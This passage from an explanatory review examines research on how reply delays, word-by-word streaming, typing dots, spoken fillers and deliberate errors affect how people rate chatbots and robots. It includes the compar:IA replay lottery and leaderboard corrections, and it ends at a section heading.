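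The ratings give only limited support for this advice. Tan and colleagues describe waits of about 9 seconds as a "sweet spot", but answers that took 9 seconds were not rated significantly higher than those that took 20 on any measure. They also found no significant difference in how the delay affected ratings of writing and advice tasks, which weakens the case for adapting the pace to the task. The ratings don't show whether a pause helps people think better, but only five people, all in the 9-second groups, said they had used the wait productively, for example to plan their next prompt.

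The paper also suggests reassuring users with messages such as "analyzing your request…". If the answer is already finished, that message would be staged effort.

A developer would also have to weigh a small gain in ratings against the time users lose. If the delay rose from 2 to 9 seconds, a user who sends 20 prompts a day would wait an extra 140 seconds each day.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

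| Experiments | Machine's task | Delays compared | Effect of the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Predicting grades, sales and football results | Mostly described in words; about 1–3 or 11–13 seconds in the last experiment | Lower perceived accuracy, and fewer picks in the last experiment |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Recommending a phone plan | Under 0.5 or about 2.3 seconds per message | More social presence for newcomers, less for experienced users |
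| Seitz | Booking travel, assessing symptoms | 1 or 4–18 seconds per message in the first three experiments | Lower usefulness and intention to use for bookings; no significant effect on intention for symptoms |
| Tan and colleagues | Writing and giving advice | 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the text starts | More thoughtfulness, some gain in usefulness, no significant change in trust |

The length of the delay alone cannot explain the conflict. A 9-second wait raised ratings of GPT-4o's answers, while waits of a similar length lowered ratings of football predictions and travel chatbots. The definition of a slow reply also differed between studies, so the delayed chatbot in Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment took about as long to reply as GPT-4o did in the fastest condition of Tan and colleagues' experiment.

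The type of task probably explains more. People can imagine that a better reply to a worried friend takes longer thought, but they see little reason for a chatbot to think hard about a train ticket. Efendić and colleagues varied the task, as did Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn, and both teams found that the effect of a delay changed with it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between separate experiments. Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but the team did not ask participants how difficult they thought the tasks were for an AI.

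The researchers also measured different things. Tan and colleagues did not ask participants to rate accuracy, so their results don't contradict the finding that slow forecasts seem less accurate. The studies also differed in what they meant by usefulness, which may explain why delays raised it for GPT-4o and lowered it for travel chatbots. Tan and colleagues' participants rated how useful the answers were, while Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn were interested in how efficiently the chatbot helped people get things done, and a delay makes a booking service less efficient.

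Where the delay falls may matter too. Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn's chatbots paused before every message, including routine questions about dates and budgets, and people had nothing new to read until the pause ended. With GPT-4o, the delay came only before the start of an answer. For a 300-token answer, waiting 9 seconds instead of 2 lengthened the whole delivery by only about half, and people could read during most of that time. None of these experiments varied the initial delay and the total time separately. Both varied naturally on the French chatbot comparison site, so its records allow a closer look.

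Comparison with faster answers probably plays a smaller part. In most of the forecasting experiments, each participant saw both fast and slow predictions, which makes slowness stand out, while users of GPT-4o experienced only one delay. But the football experiment with separate fast and slow groups still found a penalty for slowness, and the penalty grew over 12 predictions. Tan and colleagues' participants sent only five or six new prompts on average, in a single session, so we do not know whether they would have kept rating slow answers higher after weeks of use.

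### Newer models and more experienced users

Efendić et al. and Gnewuch et al. ran their experiments before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Seitz completed the thesis in 2023, but its chatbots followed prewritten scripts. Chatbot users at that time had mostly used simple ones that could reply instantly.

Tan and colleagues' participants all used AI regularly, so going by the phone-plan experiment, we would expect them to dislike delays, but they rated the slower answers as more thoughtful. This may be because they were used to chatbots that take a few seconds to reply. As Tan and colleagues point out, many services now also let users choose between a fast mode and a slower one that reasons for longer to improve accuracy. These users have good reason to associate waiting with better answers.

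Tan and colleagues expect that as models get faster, users may stop seeing quick answers as shallow. GPT-4o, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT when they ran their experiment, is now several generations old. In the forecasting experiments, people already thought of sales forecasts as easy for AI. If people come to think of writing and advice the same way, a slow answer may start to look like a sign of a weak or faulty system.

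A few extra seconds at the start will hardly matter when an AI agent works on a task for minutes or hours. Tan and colleagues suggest that people may then care more about how the system schedules the work and tells them about delays than about the length of the wait.

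## Is the same answer judged differently when it appears word by word?

People can judge the same chatbot answer quite differently depending on whether the text appears gradually or all at once. The best evidence comes from compar:IA, the French government website where visitors compare chatbots. Chen and colleagues found that identical answers won 57% of their votes there when the text appeared gradually, and 29% when it appeared in a fraction of a second.

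On compar:IA, a visitor types a prompt and two models answer side by side. The visitor can ask a follow-up question, vote for one of the answers or call it a tie, and attach labels such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect". The site names the models only after this feedback. *compar:IA*, the site team's own account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), lists speed as a possible source of bias in the votes. The team expected any such bias to favor fast answers, which visitors might find "more fluent or reliable".

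### A lottery between new and stored answers

It is usually hard to tell whether people like an answer for its content or its delivery, because long answers take longer to write, hard questions get long answers, and models that reason for longer are often better. In March 2026, a cost-saving change at compar:IA happened to separate the two.

When a visitor sent an opening prompt, the site's software drew a random number for each of the two models. Depending on the number, it either requested a new answer from the model or first looked for one the same model had recently given to the same prompt. If it found one, it replayed that answer. So whenever a stored answer existed, chance alone decided whether the visitor got a replay or a new answer. This works like a randomised experiment, because the visitors who got replays should otherwise resemble those who did not.

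Chen and colleagues used the site's public records to identify 11,699 answers from March to May 2026 that could have been either replays or new answers. About 65% were replays. The probability of a replay seems to have risen in early April, from about 0.4 to about 0.75, so they also accounted for the week in their analysis. Among answers from the same model to the same prompt, replays and new answers differed in length by about 1%, and they went to visitors with similar experience at similar times of day.

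The median new answer took 4.3 seconds to arrive in full, and the median replay took 0.3 seconds. A long replay should have taken about three seconds, because the site's code split the stored answer into about 15 pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each one, "to mimic real streaming behavior". But a fault in the server cut the pause short whenever the other model produced more text, so the replay filled its half of the screen almost at once, usually while the other answer was still arriving.

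The intended version would have been staged effort. Because of the fault, visitors got a more accurate picture: a finished text that arrived finished.

### How visitors voted

Visitors preferred the new answers. Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes (those that picked a winner) between a replay and a new answer. In their main analysis, Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and estimated that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 34 points.

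This figure leaves out ties and the many visitors who never voted. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty shrinks to 15.9 points. Across all 11,699 answers, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a vote by 1.5 points (from 11.2%) and raised its chance of losing one by 2.3 points (from 11.0%). Replays did not noticeably change how many visitors voted, so it is unlikely that they just attracted harsher voters.

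The random draw made replays and new answers similar on average, but not identical. For a stricter comparison, Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both as new answers and as replays. The 57% and 29% come from these texts. This comparison was not fully random, because each text appeared as a new answer first and its rivals varied. But the gap was still about 30 points after adjusting for the rival model and the length of the rival's answer, and it was 28 points among the 44 texts whose every appearance had been subject to the draw.

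Visitors also described the replayed text as worse. Compared with its rival, the same text was 23.2 points less likely to be labeled "complete" as a replay than as a new answer, 12.2 points more likely to be labeled "superficial", and 7.0 points more likely to be labeled "incorrect". But the labels were optional and visitors chose them along with the vote, so someone who already disliked an answer may have picked "incorrect" to justify the vote without doubting any particular claim. The votes and labels are evidence of perceived quality, but they do not show whether people would have relied less on the replayed answers.

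Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a rival answer that visitors could see being written. Visitors could also give each answer a thumbs-up, and did so for 5.6% of answers when both were new. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay shown beside a new answer, and 1.4 points lower for a replay shown beside another replay. Ordinary chatbots show one answer at a time, so the 1.4-point drop may be closer to what their operators should expect.

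The lottery also covered only prompts that people repeated, such as asking for the capital of France. The ten most common prompts account for 62% of the answers in the sample, and many of the site's visitors are students. But the finding does not rest on trivial questions alone, since more than half of the decisive votes compared answers that averaged over 1,500 characters. The estimated penalty was 48.1 points in those comparisons and 19.1 points for answers under 300 characters, but a formal test did not establish that the penalty grows with length.

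### Did it help when the writing took longer?

If people like to watch an answer arrive, they might like it more when it takes longer. To test this, Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026 in which both answers were new. The median answer took 20 seconds. They calculated whether each answer took more or less time than usual for its model and length.

A slow answer might still differ from a fast one in content, so they also used delays caused by congestion, not by the visitor's question. They measured congestion by how slowly the same model had answered other visitors on the same day. If congestion affects votes only by making people wait, comparing a model's busy and quiet days shows how waiting affects votes.

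Slower answers did not win noticeably more votes. The congestion estimate was a loss of 2.9 points for each unit on a logarithmic scale of time. Doubling the time adds ln 2, or about 0.69, units, so the estimated effect of a doubling is

−2.9 × 0.69 ≈ −2.0 points,

with a 95% interval from −5.4 to +1.4. This rules out a large gain but not a moderate loss, and a version of the analysis that ignored which model was on the left found a somewhat larger loss. By comparison, doubling the length of an answer's text went with about 10 more points in the vote.

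These results do not contradict Tan and colleagues, whose participants found a chatbot's answers more thoughtful after a longer initial wait. compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have started, so one model's slow start delays both answers and can hardly give that model an advantage in the vote. The site also records only the total time to the last word, so its data cannot be used to separate a late start from slow writing.

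Long waits did affect whether visitors kept asking questions. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of these conversations, and a wait twice as long as usual lowered that chance by about 1.3 percentage points. The drop came mostly from the slowest fifth of conversations, while moderate delays made little difference. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

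Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who let researchers record their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. These people used one model at a time and did not vote. The analysis covered 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025, half of which took 6 seconds or less. By comparing models used in the same hour, the researchers estimated that slowing a reply by one logarithmic unit, which nearly triples all but the shortest waits, made the user 1.8 percentage points less likely to send another message. On average, users sent another message after 39.2% of replies.

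The WildChat evidence is weaker for newer models. The congestion estimate was clearly negative for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 and later models it was slightly positive and too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. A missing follow-up is also hard to interpret because people may stop when they have what they need. Congestion should not make an answer more satisfying, so the delays probably discouraged some people from continuing, but nobody knows how much they would have gained from another question.

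Programmers also seem to use AI output less when it comes slowly. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that offers two pieces of code from different models inside a programmer's editor. Programmers were less likely to accept either piece when the slower one took longer to arrive. Accepting code is closer to relying on it than voting for it is, but the comparison was not randomised, and code that takes longer to generate may differ in other ways.

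### Inferred effort or easier reading?

Chen and colleagues give two possible reasons why people prefer text that arrives gradually. People may see the writing as work and give the answer credit for it, as in the labor illusion, so an answer that appears at once looks as if the system hardly tried. Gradual text may also be easier to follow and hold attention better, while people may skim a finished block or take it for a stock reply. Either reason would explain why slower streaming won no extra votes, because a slower stream shows the same amount of work, and slowing text below reading speed does not make it easier to read.

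Laboratory experiments give some support to both. In Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, 297 people imagined that they were writing a story or a business text with an AI tool. They clicked a button, and the tool's continuation appeared in one of five ways. The researchers paired texts and display styles at random, so they expected no difference in how good people thought the writing was. These are the average ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2:

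| How the text appeared | Comfortable to read | Quality | Trustworthy | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order, 160 words per minute | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| In order, 600 words per minute | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| In order, 6,000 words per minute | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Backwards, 600 words per minute | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Random order, 600 words per minute | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

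The middle speed, a little faster than most people read, scored highest for both comfort and quality. This fits the idea that people rate text higher when it is easier to read, and several participants wrote that they liked to read along. But one participant inferred effort from the speed, writing that slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made the answer seem accurate. Speed had no significant effect on trust when the text appeared in the normal order. Trust fell only for the backwards and random displays, which participants found jarring.

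The effect on quality was small. The fastest display, the closest to a replay, scored 0.14 points below the middle one. The penalty on compar:IA looks much larger, perhaps because visitors there saw two answers side by side and had to choose. When two answers are about equally good, a slight difference in impression can decide the vote.

A 2026 experiment by Jin and Gong compared text that appeared word by word with text that appeared line by line. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, people accepted the word-by-word version more readily because they felt more immersed, but the advantage was smaller when they needed to understand the content. This suggests that word-by-word text holds attention more than it helps people understand, since we might expect a larger advantage in that case if it mainly helped comprehension.

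*Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) had people adjust how fast text appeared until it felt comfortable, and the speeds they chose varied widely. The paper proposes matching the stream to each reader's pace, which would also free computing capacity for other users. An operator could therefore have good reasons to pace text even if nobody took the pace as a sign of effort.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to find out which explanation is right. Everyone would read the same answer, but some would see it appear at a comfortable pace and others would see most of it appear in a final burst. The researchers would tell half of each group that software sets the pace independently of the model's work. If people prefer gradual text because they infer effort, this information should weaken the preference, but if they prefer it just because it is easier to read, the preference should remain.

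A weaker preference would be good evidence for inferred effort, provided people still found the text equally comfortable to read, but a preference that survived would be more ambiguous because people might keep responding to visible work out of habit even after learning it is not real. Before asking for any overall rating, the researchers would also ask readers how likely a specific claim in the answer is to be correct. With answers of known accuracy, this would show whether gradual text makes people believe false claims more readily, which votes cannot show.

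Votes cast on compar:IA since October 2026 may show sooner whether slower replays still lose, though not why. That month, the site's programmers fixed the fault and let each answer stream at its own pace. If the site still uses stored answers, they should now take about three seconds to appear, as planned.

### Leaderboards built on votes

compar:IA uses its votes to rank models. Like many such leaderboards, it uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and assumes that

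log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B.

This treats every vote as a judgment of the two models. If delivery also affects votes, models get some credit or blame for how their answers were delivered. Suppose a model would win half its votes on equal terms, but the site replays its stored answers in 10% of its contests (an invented figure), always against a new answer. If it wins 22% of those contests, its overall share falls to 47.2%, and it drops in the ranking although its answers are as good as before. Chen and colleagues did not measure how far replays moved any model on the leaderboard. The risk is greatest for models that visitors often choose for popular prompts, because their answers are the ones stored.

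These votes are used for the ranking, but Termignon and colleagues also publish them for researchers and for training new models. For example, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) used 137,293 decisive votes from French conversations to study how formatting, length and vocabulary affect the outcome. Anyone who uses votes from March 2026 onwards would need to account for replays, or they may attribute a loss to an answer's wording when its delivery was the cause.

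One remedy is to correct the scores afterwards. Arena, which runs a well-known English-language leaderboard, already does this for style by adding features such as length, headings and bold text to its Bradley–Terry model. A correction for delivery could work in the same way:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + *d* × (replay of A − replay of B),

where "replay" is 1 for a stored answer and 0 for a new one. If we treat the 22% as the result between equally strong models, *d* is ln(0.22 ÷ 0.78), or about −1.3. A model would have to be good enough to win 78% of votes on equal terms just to break even as a replay. This correction only works if the site records how it delivered each answer, which compar:IA does for replays.

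Other sites prevent the problem by showing both answers in the same way. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that streams the two answers together. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which compares models that write programs, shows nothing until both models have finished and both programs have run. Its designers worried that people would favor whichever answer appeared first. The compar:IA results suggest that people can also favor the later answer, but holding both answers back should prevent either bias.

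Whether a leaderboard should remove the effects of delivery depends on what it is for. Someone who wants to know which model writes the best text should not care how a website displayed it, but someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may also care about speed and display. Votes are a poor measure of how much waiting bothers people. If both answers take two minutes, one of them still wins, and if the visitor gives up and leaves, the ranking doesn't change. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the votes together with how often people ask a follow-up question.

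## Do typing signals and spoken hesitation raise trust?

Typing dots can make a long wait less annoying, and human-sounding cues have led more customers to finish a transaction. It is much less clear that either makes people trust what a system tells them, because most researchers who tested these cues measured other outcomes.

### Typing dots during a long wait

Typing indicators come from messaging between people, where they show when the other person is writing and help people take turns. Tan and colleagues left them out of their experiment, but *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025) tested waits with and without them.

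In their first experiment, 214 university students watched a recorded chat in which a customer booked a hotel room. The chatbot replied at once, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, and showed either moving dots or nothing before each reply. Without the dots, satisfaction averaged 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies and 5.62 for 5-second waits, but 4.40 for 20-second waits. With the dots, satisfaction with the 20-second chatbot averaged 5.45. The dots made no significant difference to satisfaction with the two faster chatbots.

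The typing dots therefore offset most of the dissatisfaction caused by a long wait, but they did not make a slow chatbot more satisfying than an instant one. Much of the benefit of Buell and Norton's search display also came from offsetting the harm of a delay.

Kim and colleagues explain the result by social presence. Their analysis suggests that a long wait without dots lowered social presence, which lowered satisfaction, and that the dots prevented this. They estimated the difference the dots made through this route at 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.95, so the evidence is fairly weak. The students also rated satisfaction and social presence in the same survey, so some may have called the chatbot warm because they liked it.

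A simpler explanation is that the dots show the system is still running, whereas a blank screen for 20 seconds looks like a fault. An ordinary spinner would do the same without suggesting a person at a keyboard, so comparing the two would help show whether social presence matters. Kim and colleagues did not make this comparison or measure trust.

They nevertheless advise developers to make typing indicators more realistic, for example by varying the typing speed or simulating natural pauses, to suggest "someone thinking" behind the message. Their experiment tested only ordinary dots, so it does not support this. The advice would also change the indicator's meaning from "a reply is coming" to "somebody is writing to you".

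### Sympathy that arrives too fast

In the second experiment, 164 students watched an angry customer complain to the hotel's chatbot about unexpected charges. The chatbot solved the problem in every version of the conversation but expressed sympathy in only some. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would use a similar chatbot to book accommodation.

| Wait before each reply | Plain replies | Sympathetic replies |
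|---|---|---|
| None | 4.43 | 4.44 |
| 5 seconds | 4.15 | 5.80 |
| 20 seconds | 3.25 | 5.13 |

Instant sympathy made no difference, but sympathy after a 5-second delay added 1.65 points. Kim and colleagues think that instant sympathy seems insincere. This is plausible, although they asked about rapport with the chatbot, not sincerity. With fewer than 30 students per version on average, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

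This is a stronger case of staging than the typing dots, because the sympathetic message was ready from the start and the pause made it look thought through.

Real customers may be less forgiving than students watching a video. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021), in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, found that human-like chatbots can leave angry customers less satisfied, with a lower opinion of the company and less intention to buy from it. They attribute this to unrealistic expectations. The hotel chatbot could always fix the problem, but their explanation suggests that a sympathetic manner could backfire when a chatbot cannot.

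### Explaining a delay in words

A system can also explain why it is fast or slow. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested this in *Explaining the Wait*, a study at Delft University of Technology in which 194 people watched a recorded chat about astronomy. One chatbot replied in about 0.3 seconds. The other waited longer when its answer was longer or more complex. For example, it took just under 4 seconds to reply with a short paragraph about supernovas.

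Some participants also saw an explanation before each answer. The fast chatbot displayed a message that it was searching its knowledge base for the best match, and the slower one that it was using the question as a prompt for its latest AI model. The trust scores below are averages over four statements, rated on a 7-point scale.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instant replies | 5.58 | 6.04 |
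| Delayed replies | 5.91 | 5.81 |

The explanation raised trust in the instant chatbot but had no significant effect on trust in the delayed one. The delay had no significant effect overall. Among people who saw no explanation, trust was slightly higher in the delayed chatbot. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.044), but it used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, so this is weak evidence that the delay alone raised trust.

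The delays were also short. Participants rated the delayed chatbot's speed at 5.65 on a scale where 7 meant "very fast", so the experiment cannot show how people react when they feel they are waiting.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who know ChatGPT expect an answer to take a few seconds, so they need an explanation for an instant answer but not for a slower one. This would fit the votes on compar:IA, where visitors marked down stored answers that appeared almost at once. The site could test the idea by accurately labelling those answers as stored.

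The explanations in the Delft experiment were only partly true. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so the message about finding a stored answer was roughly right, but no model was generating the delayed answers as participants watched. The researchers call the messages "justifications" because they "do not necessarily reflect the exact mechanisms" behind a system. The higher trust in the instant chatbot is a warning because the answers were the same with and without the message, which gave no information about whether they were correct.

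The researchers also compared five styles of explanation in a pretest with ten students. A detailed message in the first person did best. Some students found a joking version insincere, and one said of it, "I always feel like it's hiding something".

### A chatbot that corrects itself

Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, went further and made a chatbot appear to hesitate and edit its text. Their software took a finished reply from GPT-3.5 and randomly picked parts of it to alter. It might type a synonym or an unnecessary word, then move the cursor back to correct it. The corrections did not improve the reply, because the final text existed before the typing began.

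Participants exchanged up to five messages about hobbies with each of three partners. One partner typed normally, one hesitated, and one hesitated and edited its messages. Zhou and Hu did not tell participants at first that the partners were AI systems, and added a waiting room of 5 to 15 seconds to make it more believable that they were human. They recruited 20 people but could analyse data from only 11.

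On a 5-point scale, human-likeness averaged 2.5 for the normal version, 1.7 for hesitation alone and 2.9 for hesitation with editing. None of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. Six people liked hesitation with editing best, three the normal version and two hesitation alone. With 11 people, this split could easily be due to chance.

The paper's abstract mentions an improvement in perceived trustworthiness, but participants did not rate trust. They did rate competence, which averaged 3.8 for the self-editing version and 3.5 for the normal one. Their comments were often about the conversation itself, because the chatbot tended to repeat itself and forget what they had said. One participant who noticed the self-editing called it "creepy". Another advised hiding the model's "intermediate output", apparently believing that the invented corrections showed how the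 model worked.

That misunderstanding is a good reason to be careful with simulated editing. A visible correction can suggest that the system checked its answer and found a mistake, but here the software had inserted the mistake in order to remove it. The next section covers errors that stay in the text.

### Selling used clothes to a chatbot

Field experiments can show whether such cues change what people do. *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) reports one run with an American retailer that buys used clothes. The retailer's Facebook Messenger chatbot asked customers what they wanted to sell and made a cash offer. If they accepted, it took their details and produced a shipping label.

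The software randomly switched three features on or off for each of 323 customers. The first was a bundle of a human first name, casual language, read receipts and a typing indicator. The second was a delay that imitated typing at 70 words per minute. The third was a joke just before the offer.

Only 27 customers reached the shipping label stage. The rate was about 2.6% with none of the features and an estimated 10.8 percentage points higher with all three. When the researchers estimated each feature's effect separately, the joke added 6.7 points, while the delay (−1.2) and the bundle with the typing indicator (+1.8) had no detectable effect. In a second experiment with 546 customers, the bundle raised the rate by about 5 points, which was barely statistically significant. Because the bundle also included a name and casual language, it is unclear how much of that increase came from the typing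 indicator.

Even the joke's effect is hard to interpret, because customers who did not get one saw a message asking them to wait while the chatbot totalled their estimate, followed by a 5-second pause. The estimate was a simple sum, so the experiment compared a joke with a little staged effort, and the joke did better.

Schanke and colleagues point out that customers who saw all three cues were more likely to give the chatbot their legal name and phone number, a possible sign of trust. But customers had to give these details to complete the sale, so this is nearly the same result as the higher completion rate.

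Another finding suggests that customers did not become less critical. The software also varied the price it offered customers for their items, around an average of $3.50 each. With all three cues, an extra dollar per item raised the chance of a sale by 21 percentage points more than it did with none. Schanke and colleagues think that a human-like chatbot makes people more inclined to negotiate or to ask whether an offer is fair. If so, the cues made customers look harder at the retailer's prices instead of trusting it without question.

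Pretending to be a person did not seem necessary either. In a small follow-up, 52 paid participants tried the chatbot with all three features, which had a human name for some and was called "Customer Service Chatbot" for others. Participants liked the labelled version somewhat better, but the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers suspect that people soon noticed they were talking to software and then saw the human name as an attempt to deceive them. In a separate test with 426 paid participants, the typing delay alone made the chatbot less likeable.

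### When a person replies too fast

Customers also use speed to judge whether they are talking to a person. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 customer-service agents and more than 250,000 chats at a company that gave its agents AI-written reply suggestions. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the suggestions helped agents reply 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy.

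After a chatbot had failed to help, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot if the human agent who took over replied very quickly. In these chats, slower human replies improved customers' sentiment.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The company gave agents the AI tool on randomly chosen dates between December 2020 and November 2021, which supports the general finding that it made replies faster and customers happier, but the company did not randomly choose which customers met a failing chatbot first. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describes a second method of analysis that confirmed the main results, but the researchers could not use it to check the effect of chatbot errors. The institute's summary also says slower replies "helped rebuild trust", but the study measured the sentiment of customers' messages.

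If the finding holds, a human agent who waits a few seconds before sending a finished reply helps the customer correctly conclude that a person has taken over, even though the wait is staged effort. This stops working once chatbots also wait and show typing dots, because the customer can no longer tell them from human agents by speed. Telling the customer plainly that a human agent has joined would be more dependable than a delay or typing dots.

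### Google Duplex and the spoken "um"

Speech gives designers more ways to imitate people. In May 2018, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of phone calls made by Duplex, an appointment-booking system. In one call, Duplex said "um" mid-sentence while booking a haircut. When the salon's employee asked for a moment, it answered "mm-hmm", and the audience laughed. The employee gave no sign of realising that the caller was a machine.

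The Google engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias explained at the time that these sounds smoothed the joins between pieces of synthetic speech and let the other person know that the system was still processing. They also reported that people found conversations with such sounds more familiar and natural. Duplex deliberately delayed some replies, because a slower reply to a complicated sentence could sound more natural than an immediate one. The person on the phone could not distinguish these added pauses from those that covered real computation.

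Critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, objected mainly that the salon's employee did not know the caller was a machine. Only the person using Duplex had chosen it. Within days, Google promised to build disclosure into the product, and the calls it demonstrated to journalists that June began by identifying Google's automated booking service. Some laws now require bots to identify themselves in certain situations. Disclosure corrects a false belief about who is calling, but a listener who knows the caller is software may still take an "um" as a sign of thought or doubt.

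In a field experiment, Xu, Dai and Yan (*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, 2026) studied automated calls offering freight jobs to 11,000 truck drivers on the Chinese platform YunYou Freight. When the bot identified itself as a bot at the start, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections raised the response rate by more than 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' stated intention to accept a job by 10.1%. These additions also improved results when the bot had identified itself.

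Xu and colleagues suggest greater trust as one plausible explanation, which they infer from drivers giving more information to the bot with fillers. But drivers may simply have found the calls more pleasant or easier to follow, and fillers take time to say, which would account for some of the calls' extra length. The experiment tested interjections and fillers together, so it cannot show whether hesitation helped or whether a livelier voice would have worked as well. It also does not show whether drivers thought the bot was more competent. The platform has adopted the design anyway, which makes sense for a company that wants more drivers to take jobs.

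Consumer voice assistants now hesitate too. TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice* describes "umms", "hmms", sighs and pauses halfway through a thought. The writer at first thought the voice was broken, and after three long "hmmms" in a row could not concentrate on the answer. This is one person's reaction, but a sound that seems natural once may become irritating in an assistant that someone uses every day, and a short call about a freight job would hardly reveal that risk.

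### What an honest "um" would require

People say "um" partly to keep their turn while they work out what to say, and "mm-hmm" to show that they are listening. Software can use both truthfully. Duplex's "mm-hmm" was accurate in the way that mattered to the employee, since the system was still on the line and waiting. A developer can check whether an "um" really fills a gap by removing it. If the answer then starts sooner, the "um" was causing the delay.

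Hesitation can also suggest doubt, even when it matches a real delay. An assistant that says "um" during a slow network request may sound unsure of an answer that is reliable. It can avoid this confusion by giving the true reason for the wait, such as "I'm checking the restaurant's calendar."

A company that wants hesitation to signal uncertainty should check whether hesitant answers are wrong more often than fluent ones. A speech model trained on recordings of people may say "um" where people usually do, even when the model is unlikely to be wrong.

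## Do deliberate mistakes make an AI system more trusted?

Small mistakes can make a system more likeable or human-like, but there is little experimental evidence that they make people trust it more. In one experiment that measured trust directly, people trusted a faulty robot less but still followed its instructions.

The hope that a mistake might make an AI system more trusted comes largely from the pratfall effect, in which a blunder makes a capable person more attractive. Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) tested this in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*. They had 48 male students listen to a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team. The candidate answered either 92% or 30% of the difficult questions correctly, and in half the recordings he then spilled coffee over himself. The accident raised the able candidate's average attractiveness score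 by 9.4 points, from 20.8 to 30.2, but lowered the mediocre candidate's by 20.3 points, from 17.8 to −2.5.

Aronson and colleagues suggest that a superior person can seem superhuman and distant, and that a blunder brings them closer. But the blunder in their experiment was spilling coffee, which had nothing to do with answering quiz questions, and listeners had already heard how good the candidate was. A chatbot's typo might work in the same way, but a wrong fact is evidence that the chatbot is bad at its job. The experiment also measured attraction, and people can like someone without trusting their answers.

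### Clumsy robots

In *To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013), 62 people put away nine kitchen items with help from a humanoid robot. The robot gave everyone the same spoken instructions, which were enough to complete the task. It stood still for one group, made gestures that matched its words for another, and made 21 gestures for a third, 11 of which were wrong, such as pointing down while saying "up there". The ratings below are out of 5.

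| Robot's behaviour | How likeable it was | Wish to live with it | Users' rating of their own competence | Items not put away correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 3.69 | 2.63 | 4.60 | 2.8% |
| Speech with matching gestures | 3.92 | 2.95 | 4.67 | 2.7% |
| Speech with some wrong gestures | 4.36 | 3.90 | 4.05 | 11.1% |

The robot with the wrong gestures got the highest ratings, but its users performed worst. They misplaced about one item each, compared with about one for every four people in the other groups. They also rated their own competence lower, so some may have blamed themselves for confusion the robot caused.

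This result is weaker evidence than it seems that mistakes make a robot more likeable. Participants rated the robot with wrong gestures significantly more likeable than the motionless one, but not significantly more likeable than the one with matching gestures. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the mistakes, so some of the benefit may have come from movement alone. Several participants also told the experimenter that the robot was "cheeky" or was trying to fool them, so they may have liked it because they thought it was being mischievous.

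A later paper, *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), directly compared a faulty robot with a flawless one. Forty-five people answered a small robot's questions and built things from LEGO on its instructions. For 21 of them, the robot made eight planned errors, such as cutting the participant off, repeating a sentence six times, and repeatedly failing to grasp an object.

Participants liked the faulty robot more, at 4.30 out of 5 against 3.93, and rated the two about equally intelligent (3.33 and 3.23). The difference in liking was only just significant (p = 0.044), and would not be significant after a strict correction for testing three ratings. If errors made the robot likeable by making it seem human, as the pratfall explanation holds, the faulty robot should also have scored higher for human-likeness. It scored lower (1.97 against 2.33), though not significantly.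 Perhaps participants liked it because they found it funny, since laughter was a typical reaction to the errors.

Participants had little to lose in the LEGO task, and the errors did not affect how well the robot knew its subject. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Ragni and others in which a robot competed against people in reasoning and memory games and made mistakes in the games themselves. Participants enjoyed playing against the faulty robot more, but rated it less competent, reliable and intelligent.

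### Following a robot that people do not trust

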